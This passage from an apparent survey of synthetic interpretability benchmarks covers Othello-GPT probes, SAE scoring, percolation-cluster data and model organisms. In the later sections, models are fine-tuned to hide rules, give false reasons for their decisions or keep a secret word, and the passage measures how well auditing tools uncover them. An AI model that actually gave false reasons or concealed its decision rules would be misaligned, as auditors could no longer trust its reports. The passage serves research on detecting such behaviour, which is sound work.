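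Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the best accuracy they report across the layers:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
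|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if the player about to move is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when s × p is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of s and p has the right sign in all four cases. So even if the network stores both s and p in linear form, a linear probe can't read the colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can because it can compute their product.

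The 75% accuracy also makes sense for a probe that can recognise empty squares but has to guess every colour. Squares were empty about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so such a probe would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues were right that black and white have no simple linear form in this network, but wrong to extend that to the board as a whole. Their interventions did not reveal the mistake, because when they adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. Nanda and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 errors in the predicted moves after these interventions, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. Simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction gave 0.10. An intervention can therefore work well with labels that don't match how the network stores the information.

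Even with better labels, accurate probes don't prove that the network works out every flip. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were already 90.9% accurate at the earliest point Nanda and colleagues tested, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that they worked even on a one-layer Othello network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with simple summaries of the game that ignore flips, such as who first played on a square and how long ago. It concluded that the case for an internal board is strongest when the labels are relative to the player.

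### Scoring SAEs against the board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this setting into a benchmark for SAEs. They used Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design that was trained on 16 million human games. The chess network reads games as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

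The ground truth is a list of yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 64 × 2 = 128 of these and chess has 64 × 12 = 768. Chess also has a separate set of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only immediately before white's moves, so that "white" and "mine" always meant the same thing.

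They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. A unit counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. Coverage measures whether each property has a unit of its own:

coverage = average over properties g of [ max over units i and thresholds t of F1(i, g) ]

Board reconstruction measures whether the units together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues first found every unit that was right at least 95% of the time as a sign of some property. On 1,000 other games, they then predicted that a property was present whenever any of its units was on:

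reconstruction = average over boards b of [ max over t of F1(predicted board, b) ]

The two can differ. Suppose five units each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33. Coverage for this property is then only 0.33, even though one of the five units fires exactly when the knight is on f3.

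The actual results show a similar gap. These are the best scores for each method:

| Score | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The SAEs preserved most of the information about the board, but they usually did not represent each combination of square and piece with a single unit. Unlike the automated descriptions that Heap and colleagues tested, both scores clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones. Both were also higher for SAEs with 8,192 units than for SAEs with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not show.

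Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key contains only what researchers thought to include, so an SAE gets no credit for finding anything else. The scores also apply only to networks trained on these games. For language models, most researchers now use SAEBench, a suite of indirect measures that Chanin describes as the "de-facto standard".

Othello is still used to test SAEs. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether SAEs make it easier to detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations without labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, and compared the four turns starting with the suspect move with the four before it. The activations tended to move less than usual from an illegal move onwards. This comparison separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activations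 and about 0.75 with the best of eight types of SAE, the Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a unit fires and how strongly. SpaDE, which had succeeded on the English grammar, was among the eight but did not come first. Cao and colleagues did not test whether these changes in the activations cause anything.

### A clean board update or many local rules

The obvious way to follow a game of Othello is to update a stored board after each move, placing the new disc and flipping the trapped ones. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this one move at a time. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to replace the sequential calculation with a more parallel one, as with belief updates in hidden Markov models.

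Part of the network's method seems to rely on players alternating turns. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that look only at every second move, which picks out the moves of one player. This stops working when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the transcript doesn't record passes. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass. The drop is consistent with a method based on alternation, though passes may also be harder because they are rare.

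Cao and colleagues describe two studies that give further evidence from individual neurons. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, found a neuron that fires after a particular kind of capture and updates the network's record of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to describe when it fires as a combination of board conditions. Neurons that check whether a move would trap discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

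One such rule might be "if D4 is mine, E4 is yours and F4 is empty, then F4 is a legal move". A network with enough of these rules for different lines of squares could predict legal moves without any general procedure for trapping discs.

The network doesn't always seem to rely on the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

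*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that several layers build a model of the board while also using it, so controlling the network may require changes at more than one layer. A benchmark could mark a correct account of such a network as wrong if it is designed on the assumption that the network completes its board model at one layer and only then selects a move.

The training games also affect how reliably a network plays legal moves. When Li and colleagues trained the same design on championship games, its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on such games can accept a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games when Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other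 legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

Local rules also complicate Karvonen and colleagues' coverage score. If an SAE had a unit for "D4 is mine, E4 is yours and F4 is empty", the unit would be active only when D4 is mine, but it would miss most positions where D4 is mine. Its F1 for that property would therefore be low, even if the unit matched exactly what a neuron in the network computes.

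## Hierarchical data built from percolation clusters

The grammars in the last section describe how parts make up a whole, as when a sentence contains a verb phrase that contains a verb. Categories form a different kind of hierarchy, in which a dachshund is a dog and a dog is an animal. SynthSAEBench puts a category hierarchy directly into artificial activations, whereas Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, put one into the data and let a network learn its own representation. They take the data's structure from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed pieces join up, such as the pores that let water through ground coffee.

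### The critical point

In site percolation, each site of a large grid is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Neighbouring filled sites belong to the same cluster. When p is small, every cluster is small. Above a critical value, p_c, one cluster extends across the whole grid, however large the grid is.

The critical value is easy to calculate on a tree, where paths never loop back. Suppose every site has z neighbours. A walker who moves outwards from a filled site has z − 1 new neighbours to try at each step, and on average (z − 1)p of them are filled. If this number is below 1, the cluster dies out, and if it is above 1, the cluster can go on forever. So

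p_c = 1/(z − 1)

With three neighbours per site, p_c is 1/2. At p = 0.4, a filled site has on average 1.2 filled neighbours and 0.96 sites of its cluster two steps away, and each further step adds 0.8 times as many sites as the last. Counting the site itself, the average cluster size is 7. At p = 0.49 it is 74.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1/2.

High-dimensional grids behave much like trees because random paths in them rarely cross. A site in a d-dimensional grid has 2d neighbours, so the critical point is about 1/(2d − 1), or 0.5% in 100 dimensions. Brill and Carlson set p to exactly the critical value.

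### What follows from being at the critical point

At the critical point, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), so clusters twice as large are about 5.7 times rarer. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, derives this exponent by calculating the average size of the cluster around a filled site in two ways. Just below the critical point, the average grows as 1/(p_c − p), as in the example above. Cluster sizes also follow a power law, s^(−τ), up to a cut-off, so the average is roughly (cut-off)^(3 − τ). The cut-off grows as 1/(p_c − p)², so the two calculations agree only if 2(3 − τ) = 1, which gives τ = 5/2.

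The clusters are also four-dimensional, however many dimensions the grid has. A random path of l steps ends about √l steps from its start, so its length grows as the square of the distance it covers. The number of sites in a large cluster grows as the square of the length of its paths. The number of sites therefore grows as the fourth power of the cluster's radius, so doubling the radius gives 16 times as many sites.

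The clusters have no loops, so removing any one connection, or bond, splits a cluster into two smaller clusters with the same statistical properties. Each of those can be split in the same way, down to single points, which produces nested categories. The data are also sparse, because each input belongs to one cluster and the categories in all the others are irrelevant to it.

Brill and Carlson present this as an advantage because the theory fixes these properties, whereas SynthSAEBench's designers had to choose how many children each feature has and how often each feature fires. But p is also a setting, and the cluster sizes depend on it. Well below the critical point there are no large clusters, and well above it one cluster contains almost all the data. Brill and Carlson say the critical regime "may enable both useful and efficient learning". That makes it interesting to study but doesn't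 show that natural data are critical.

### Why data might form such clusters

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) introduced the model to try to explain why a network's error falls as a power law when the network or its dataset grows. A language model may have to write a sonnet, a Python program or a chess move, which all call for different behaviour. In the percolation model, every site of the grid is a possible input, and a bond joins two neighbouring inputs if the same behaviour works for both. Each cluster is then a subtask within which a network can generalise, but the network can only memorise inputs that have no bonds.

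Brill treats the pattern of bonds as random because a general-purpose learning system receives its inputs in a format unrelated to the structure of the task. This argument seems least convincing where format and content are related, as in images, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. Brill proposes defining the grid only after removing such regularities, but this is hard to do for real data. Brill and Carlson list the randomness assumption among the model's limitations.

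### Building a cluster together with its hierarchy

Nobody can simulate percolation directly in 100 dimensions, because a grid with only ten positions per dimension would have 10¹⁰⁰ sites. Brill and Carlson instead generate clusters with the right statistics and then place them in space.

The cluster sizes come from adding points one at a time. Each new point starts its own cluster with probability q = 1/3. Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, chosen with probability proportional to cluster size. The resulting sizes follow a power law with exponent (2 − q)/(1 − q), which equals the required 5/2 when q = 1/3.

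The next step is to choose the bonds within each cluster. For a critical cluster of a given size, every possible tree connecting its points is equally likely. Brill and Carlson's algorithm, the cyclic coalescent, draws one of these trees at random and builds the hierarchy of latent variables at the same time:

1. Arrange the points in a random circle, with each point as its own block and its own latent variable.
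2. Pick a point at random from the whole circle, then pick a random point from the next block round.
3. Add a bond between the two points and merge their blocks.
4. Create a latent variable for the merged block, as the parent of the two blocks' latent variables.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only one block is left.

Suppose the circle is a, b, c, d. The algorithm first picks b, then c from the next block, and joins them. It then picks a, happens to pick b from the next block, {b, c}, and joins a to b. Finally, it picks c from the block {a, b, c} and joins it to d, the next block. The result is the chain a–b–c–d, with its bonds added in the order bc, ab, cd.

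The circle makes the algorithm fast without changing the odds. Pitman showed in 1999 that adding the bonds of a random tree in random order is equivalent to merging blocks i and j with probability

(nᵢ + nⱼ) / (n(k − 1))

where n is the number of points, k is the number of blocks, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the sizes of the two blocks. In a random circle, block j comes straight after block i with probability 1/(k − 1), and the first pick lands in block i with probability nᵢ/n. Multiplying these, and adding the case where i comes after j, gives Pitman's formula. In the example, once b and c have merged, their block merges next with a with probability 3/8 and with d with probability 3/8, which leaves 2/8 for a and d merging with each other. As a check, Brill and Carlson generated 500,000 trees on six points and found that the 1,296 possible trees came up equally often, apart from random variation.

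### From the hierarchy to a target

The three merges in the example give this hierarchy. The numbers are the values of the latent variables on the path from the top to b:

```
{a, b, c, d}: 1.0
├── {a, b, c}: −0.4
│   ├── {b, c}: 0.6
│   │   ├── b: 0.2
│   │   └── c
│   └── a
└── d
```

Brill and Carlson draw each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network's task is to predict a number for each point, which depends on the values along its path:

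y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_D) / √(1 + D)

Here z₀ is the value at the top, z_D is the point's own value, and D is the number of steps between them. The square root keeps targets at different depths on a similar scale. For b, D is 3, so the target is (1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2)/√4 = 1.4/2 = 0.7. Point c shares all of b's values except the last. If c's last value is −0.6, its target is (1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6)/√4 = 0.6/2 = 0.3.

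The network receives only a point's position. The program places one point of the cluster and then puts each neighbour one random step away from it. Random steps in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so points l bonds apart end up about √l steps apart. In the chain, a and d are three bonds apart, so they are about 1.7 steps apart.

The positions alone do not determine the hierarchy. If the bonds of the same chain had formed in the order ab, cd, bc, the categories would have been {a, b} and {c, d}, and no category would have contained just b and c. A network therefore has to infer the categories mainly from the targets.

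### Training networks on the data

Brill and Carlson generated two datasets in 100 dimensions, one with a single cluster of 200,000 points and the other with 2 million points in many clusters. They dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 points from the second dataset. Under their formula for cluster sizes, clusters of 500 or more points hold only about 6% of all points, so roughly 120,000 points probably remained.

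They trained a network on each dataset. Both networks were stacks of three MLP blocks, similar to the MLP layers of a transformer but without attention. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the targets that each method explained:

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Ridge regression did much worse than the networks, so the task is not linear. Brill and Carlson use the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the target of the closest known point, to estimate the best score achievable in practice. The method does well because points close together share most of their latent variables, so they tend to have similar targets. A network could therefore also do well without representing the hierarchy.

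Brill and Carlson trained on 80% of the points, which probably made this easier. In an earlier post, *progress update synthetic models of natural data*, Brill advised training on only a tiny part of a generated dataset, because a real training set contains only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Brill also advised repeating any study with several random seeds, but Brill and Carlson report results for only one seed per dataset.

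### What the probes found

To see whether the networks represented the hierarchy, Brill and Carlson trained linear probes to read the latent variables' values from the activations. They trained a separate probe for every fifth level of the hierarchy, from the top down to level 200, and left out latent variables that covered fewer than 150 points. Probes on the activations consistently had lower errors than probes on the raw input, though the advantage was smaller for latent variables that covered many points. Brill and Carlson suggest that broad categories may already be fairly easy to tell apart by position, so decoding them takes less nonlinear computation.

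The errors were very similar in all three blocks, so there was no sign that the network works out broad categories first and adds finer ones later. Three blocks couldn't have added them one level at a time, because a point in a cluster of size s has about √(πs/2) latent variables above it on average, which is about 560 for the 200,000-point cluster. A hierarchy that split every category in half would need only 18 levels. Percolation hierarchies are deeper because most of their splits, unlike those in most natural taxonomies, separate a small group from a much larger one, as when the example separates d from the other three points.

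Such depth would also complicate scoring a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these networks. An SAE with one unit per latent variable would need about 560 active units on a typical input, but the residual stream of the one-cluster network has only 256 dimensions. A benchmark would have to specify which latent variables an SAE should find.

The probing results are also limited as evidence. Brill and Carlson call the experiments a proof of concept and say that causal interventions are needed, since the probes show only correlations. They also don't report probes on an untrained network, which would help separate the effect of training from the effect of giving the probes more numbers. The raw input has 100 numbers, while the residual stream has 256 or 512 and the hidden layers inside the blocks have 1,024 or 2,048. The hidden layers gave the lowest errors, as one would expect if the extra numbers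 helped. In the hidden Markov model benchmark described earlier, probes did about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones.

The probes were also tested on new points from the same categories they were trained on. A probe could therefore learn where each category lies in the activations and assign it the right value, even if the network doesn't represent that value. At the top level of the one-cluster dataset, all points have the same value, so a probe could be perfectly accurate while ignoring the activations.

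Another problem with treating the values as ground truth is that the targets don't determine them. In the example, adding 1 to the value of {b, c} and subtracting 1 from the values of b and c leaves every target unchanged. The same is possible for any latent variable with two children. A network could therefore predict every target perfectly using values that differ from the ground truth. The normal distribution makes some sets of values more likely than others, but doesn't single one out.

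### Part-whole structure: the Random Hierarchy Model

Percolation data have no parts, because the hierarchy relates whole data points to one another. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) instead studies a hierarchy of parts within each data point, using the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar with a fixed number of levels, L. The grammar replaces a class label with s symbols, then replaces each of those with s lower-level symbols, and so on down to the bottom level. Every symbol has m possible replacements, which are synonyms because they all stand for the same thing. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and must predict the label.

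| | Percolation data | Random Hierarchy Model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hierarchy | Taxonomic: a dog is an animal | Compositional: a face has eyes |
| What the tree organises | Data points | Parts of one data point |
| What the network predicts | A number | A class |
| Change across layers | No clear progression | Later layers ignore synonyms at higher levels |

With two symbols per group, three levels, eight classes and eight synonyms per symbol, an input has eight symbols and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need only about

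(number of classes) × mᴸ

examples, which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 in this case. Networks with two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. The deep networks could learn from so few examples because small groups of symbols are correlated with the label, and synonyms have the same correlations. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules without these correlations, the networks' error stayed close to chance, even when they trained on more than 90% of the possible inputs.

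To measure what each layer had learned, they also replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and compared the change in the layer's activations with the difference in its activations between two unrelated inputs. A score near 0 means that the layer treats synonyms alike. Synonyms at the lowest level were treated alike from the second layer onward, those at the next level from the third, and so on.

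The percolation networks did not show this orderly progression, but the two results are hard to compare. Cagnetta and colleagues made these measurements on convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols layer by layer, much like the hierarchy in the data. The percolation networks had no built-in match to their data, and the probes measured something different, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the results comes from the type of hierarchy.

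The Random Hierarchy Model also leaves out some features of real data, including ambiguity. Each group of symbols can stand for at most one thing, whereas many sentences have more than one possible parse. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that uses the model extensively, notes that if the model allowed such ambiguity, a network would probably need wider context to work out the most likely structure.

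Natural data combine both kinds of hierarchy. For example, a dog is an animal and has a tail. Categories in natural data can also overlap. In the percolation model, any two categories are either separate or nested, so a text could not belong to both "French" and "about cooking" unless one category contained the other. Brill and Carlson suggest that percolation above the critical point, where clusters can contain loops, might allow overlapping concepts.

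### Structure in the data or in the activations

Putting the structure in the data lets researchers avoid deciding in advance what a network's features look like. SynthSAEBench makes every feature a single direction, so it can't show whether networks represent hierarchies that way. Brill predicts that they often don't. A network has to represent both which cluster an input belongs to and where in the cluster it lies. Because the clusters are four-dimensional, Brill expects representing the position to take four dimensions. An SAE that assigns one direction to each feature would break such a representation into pieces. Training networks on percolation data could test this prediction.

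The drawback is that an SAE may fail on a network trained on percolation data because the network never represented the ground-truth variables, which can't happen on SynthSAEBench. Brill and Carlson propose checking whether networks trained on percolation data produce activations like those in SynthSAEBench, which would test some of that benchmark's assumptions about real networks.

They also propose training SAEs on the percolation networks to see whether familiar problems appear, such as absorption (described earlier) and feature splitting, in which several more specific units in a larger SAE replace a single unit in a smaller one. Brill suggests that both happen in language models because concepts are nested at many levels, as percolation clusters are. If neither problem appeared, that would count against the percolation model.

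Finding absorption and splitting would be weaker evidence for the percolation model, because simpler hierarchies produce them too. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies of toy models generally report both when features are hierarchical. The four-dimensional features would be a more distinctive prediction to test in language models.

A direct comparison with language models would also require a dataset made of tokens. The percolation inputs are vectors and the targets are single numbers, so researchers can't yet use them to train a transformer on next-token prediction. Brill and Carlson leave versions with tokens and classification tasks to future work.

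## Language models fine-tuned to follow a known rule

Most of the benchmarks described so far use small networks trained from scratch. A more realistic option is to fine-tune a pretrained language model until it follows a rule that researchers choose. They then know what the model will decide on almost any input and which parts of the input matter, but not how it reaches the decision. Ordinary fine-tuning does not assign the computation to particular components, as the training behind InterpBench does.

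Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained behaviour a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 model organisms to test whether interpretability tools help people work out a hidden rule. They worried that earlier tests credited tools with information that anyone could have obtained by asking the model.

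### How Pando hides a rule

Each Pando model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. The rule is a randomly chosen decision tree, which is a series of tests on the fields. A tree of depth d uses d fields, and d ranges from 1 to 4.

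Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples for each rule. They used about 1,000 wordings and tested each model on a wording it had never seen. They discarded about one in ten models for being less than 95% accurate on new examples.

The training also controlled what reasons, if any, the models gave for their answers. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third learned to give no reason, and the rest learned to give the correct answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that used different fields. For example, the stated reason that a request breaks the policy might be that the user is unauthorised, even though the model's decisions do not depend on authorisation.

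A formula in the paper shows why this matters. Let Z be everything the agent investigating the model has without a tool, and let W be the tool's output. The most that W can add to the best achievable accuracy is

gain ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about the decision beyond what is already in Z. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the model's own words already reveal the rule, I is zero, and even a perfect tool can't improve the score.

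### What counts as recovering the rule

Suppose a model recommends a car only if it is used and costs at most $81,000:

```
Is the car used?
├── no: don't buy
└── yes: does it cost $81,000 or less?
    ├── yes: buy
    └── no: don't buy
```

Pando scores a proposed rule in two ways. Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that the rule predicts on unseen inputs. Field F1 compares the fields the rule mentions with the fields that matter, combining precision and recall as before. If half the cars are used and prices are spread evenly between $5,000 and $100,000, some possible answers would score as follows:

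| Proposed rule | Accuracy | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy if used | 90% | 0.67 |
| Buy if used and at most $62,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Buy if used and at least 20 miles per gallon | 84% | 0.50 |
| Buy if used and at most $81,000 | 100% | 1 |

The first two rules predict equally well, but only the second has the right fields. The third includes an irrelevant field and still predicts 84% of decisions correctly.

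A perfect score on both measures would still not show how a model makes its decisions. A tree that checks the price first makes exactly the same decisions. So does a rule that adds $95,000 to the price of every new car and then buys any car whose total is at most $81,000. A network could compute that sum without checking the two conditions separately. The code release describes the models as having "planted decision-tree circuits", but the training only ensured that they make the tree's decisions.

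### Which tools helped

The agent that investigates a model receives ten random inputs with the model's decisions, and usually the output of one tool on those inputs. One language model, GPT-5.1, proposes a rule, and another, GPT-4.1, applies it to new inputs. The baseline agent sees only the ten examples. The other agents also receive one of the following:

- The model's own explanation, obtained by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.
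- Gradients, which measure how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the representation of each input word changed slightly. Adding these up for the words in a field gives the field's importance.
- RelP, which is similar but uses modified rules to pass importance backwards through the network.
- The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, so that they can be read as words.
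- SAE units, ranked by their estimated effect on the answer and accompanied by short text descriptions.
- Circuit tracing, which produces a graph of how units similar to those of an SAE affect one another and the answer.

The table shows accuracy for the three groups of models, and field F1 for the models that give no reasons:

| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Field F1 |
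|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 0.62 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 0.66 |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 0.78 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 0.74 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 0.62 |
| SAE units | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 0.63 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 0.60 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, RelP worked best. The logit lens, SAE units and circuit tracing were no better than using no tool. Most of the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about two points, so the differences between the weaker tools mean little.

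RelP improved field F1 much more than accuracy. For trees of depth four, it raised field F1 from 0.34 to 0.57, but accuracy only from 57% to 61% (guessing would give about 50%). Zhong and colleagues explain that even when the agent knows the right fields, it must still work out the numeric cut-offs from ten examples.

They then calculated how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores for the car models depended on whether the rule used the field. This was 56% for RelP, 19% for gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, so the logit lens reflected the general subject of the task more than the decision. In a related test, price scored higher on average than fuel economy, even when the rule used fuel economy and not price.

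The poor results could also come from how the agents received the information. Circuit tracing produced so much output that Zhong and colleagues had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. To separate the signal from the agent's skill in using it, they measured how often a field scored higher in models whose rules used it than in models whose rules did not. This measure, the AUROC, was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients and about 0.5, or chance, for SAE units. However, the SAE scores depended on whether a unit's description mentioned the field, so the fault could be in the descriptions rather than the units. In one model whose rule depended only on whether a car was used, the top unit in the first layer was described as "code structure and related programming concepts". The test did not include circuit tracing.

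Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigating agent. It tried 78 versions, including several that used SAE units, attention weights or hidden states, and found no useful new source of information. The best version combined RelP with the model's own explanations and a better procedure for finding rules. In the two scenarios not used for development, its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for RelP alone.

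### Predicting decisions without a mechanism

A program with no access to the network did about as well as gradients. It generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that agreed with the ten examples, and combined their votes to predict each new input. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models with no reasons, 76.3% for those with true reasons and 78.5% for those with false ones. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. Still, its success means that an agent could match the accuracy of gradients just by making better use of the examples. RelP's field F1 is stronger evidence that the network's internals helped, since the program reached only 0.68.

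Even the correct fields can be found without looking inside the network, which is how Zhong and colleagues produced the answer key. They changed one field at a time, 10,000 times, and counted a field as relevant if the model's decision changed more than 1% of the time. An investigator who could do the same would not need an interpretability tool. Pando prevents this by limiting the agent to ten random examples. When Claude Code proposed testing the model on altered inputs, the researchers told it this was against the rules.

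Pando mainly measures how well information from inside a network can replace further queries. Such information could be valuable because an auditor can't try every input. Its advantage was largest when examples were scarce. With only three examples, RelP was about 10 points more accurate than the baseline for models that gave no reasons or false reasons. But a list of important fields doesn't explain how the network combines them.

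Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real auditors can choose their queries, and that real behaviour rarely depends on ten clearly labelled fields. In a post about *Pando*, they say they chose specific decision rules to get a clear ground truth. They accept that success on the benchmark does not guarantee success on harder problems, but they find it concerning that most tools fail even on this one.

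### Traces of the fine-tuning

A tool can also succeed by detecting side effects of the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. Some believed false facts, some had learned from bad advice, one loved cats, and others had a secret word to hide. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

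δ = average of (h′ − h)

Here h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation and h is the original's. They translated δ into words with methods such as the logit lens, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. In a model trained on false facts about baking, δ translated into words such as "Culinary". When they added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

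An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble identifying the details. The first scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by assigning higher probability to text about cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along δ to their original values. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on broad data to produce a chat model left little or no trace.

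Traces like these make a benchmark easier than the problem it represents. A tool can find the subject of the training by detecting a constant bias towards cakes, without explaining how the model chooses an oven temperature. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while still teaching the behaviour. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten was enough to weaken the traces considerably, and with equal amounts their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

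Pando is less vulnerable to this problem. All its car models have the same subject, which the agent already knows, so detecting the subject doesn't help predict decisions. Zhong and colleagues also tried mixing in general text or instructions, with one unrelated sample for every four about cars. RelP and gradients still did better than the baseline for trees up to depth three, while the other tools mostly stayed close to it.

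### The same behaviour from different training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how well interpretability tools appear to work. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

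They used three methods to add a quirk to a finished model:

- Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that show the quirk.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on documents that describe the quirk indirectly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, of which the preferred one shows the quirk.

They tried each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh method, integrated DPO, they put the quirk into less than 2.5% of the data for the model's original preference training. They consider this more realistic because there is no separate stage devoted to the quirk.

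A quirk that appears more often is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. The table gives results for submarine models based on OLMo 2 1B. The last column shows how much probability the logit lens assigned to relevant words when applied to the difference between the quirky model's final-layer activations and those of the original model.

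| Training method | Military prompts that led to submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 68.7% |

With the logit lens, the quirk was 20 times as visible in one model as in another that showed the quirk slightly more often. A developer who tested the method only on the transcript model would think it worked very well. The method also depended on comparison with the original model. When Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the quirky models alone, relevant words had a probability of at most about 0.001% in that layer. A model audited in practice may have no harmless earlier version to compare it with.

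The ranking of the training methods varied between quirks, and sometimes between base models. Integrated DPO usually produced one of the two lowest scores, except when the logit lens was used on the Italian food quirk. Training on new synthetic data made the submarine quirk harder to detect with every training method and tool tested. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but this was tested only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect.

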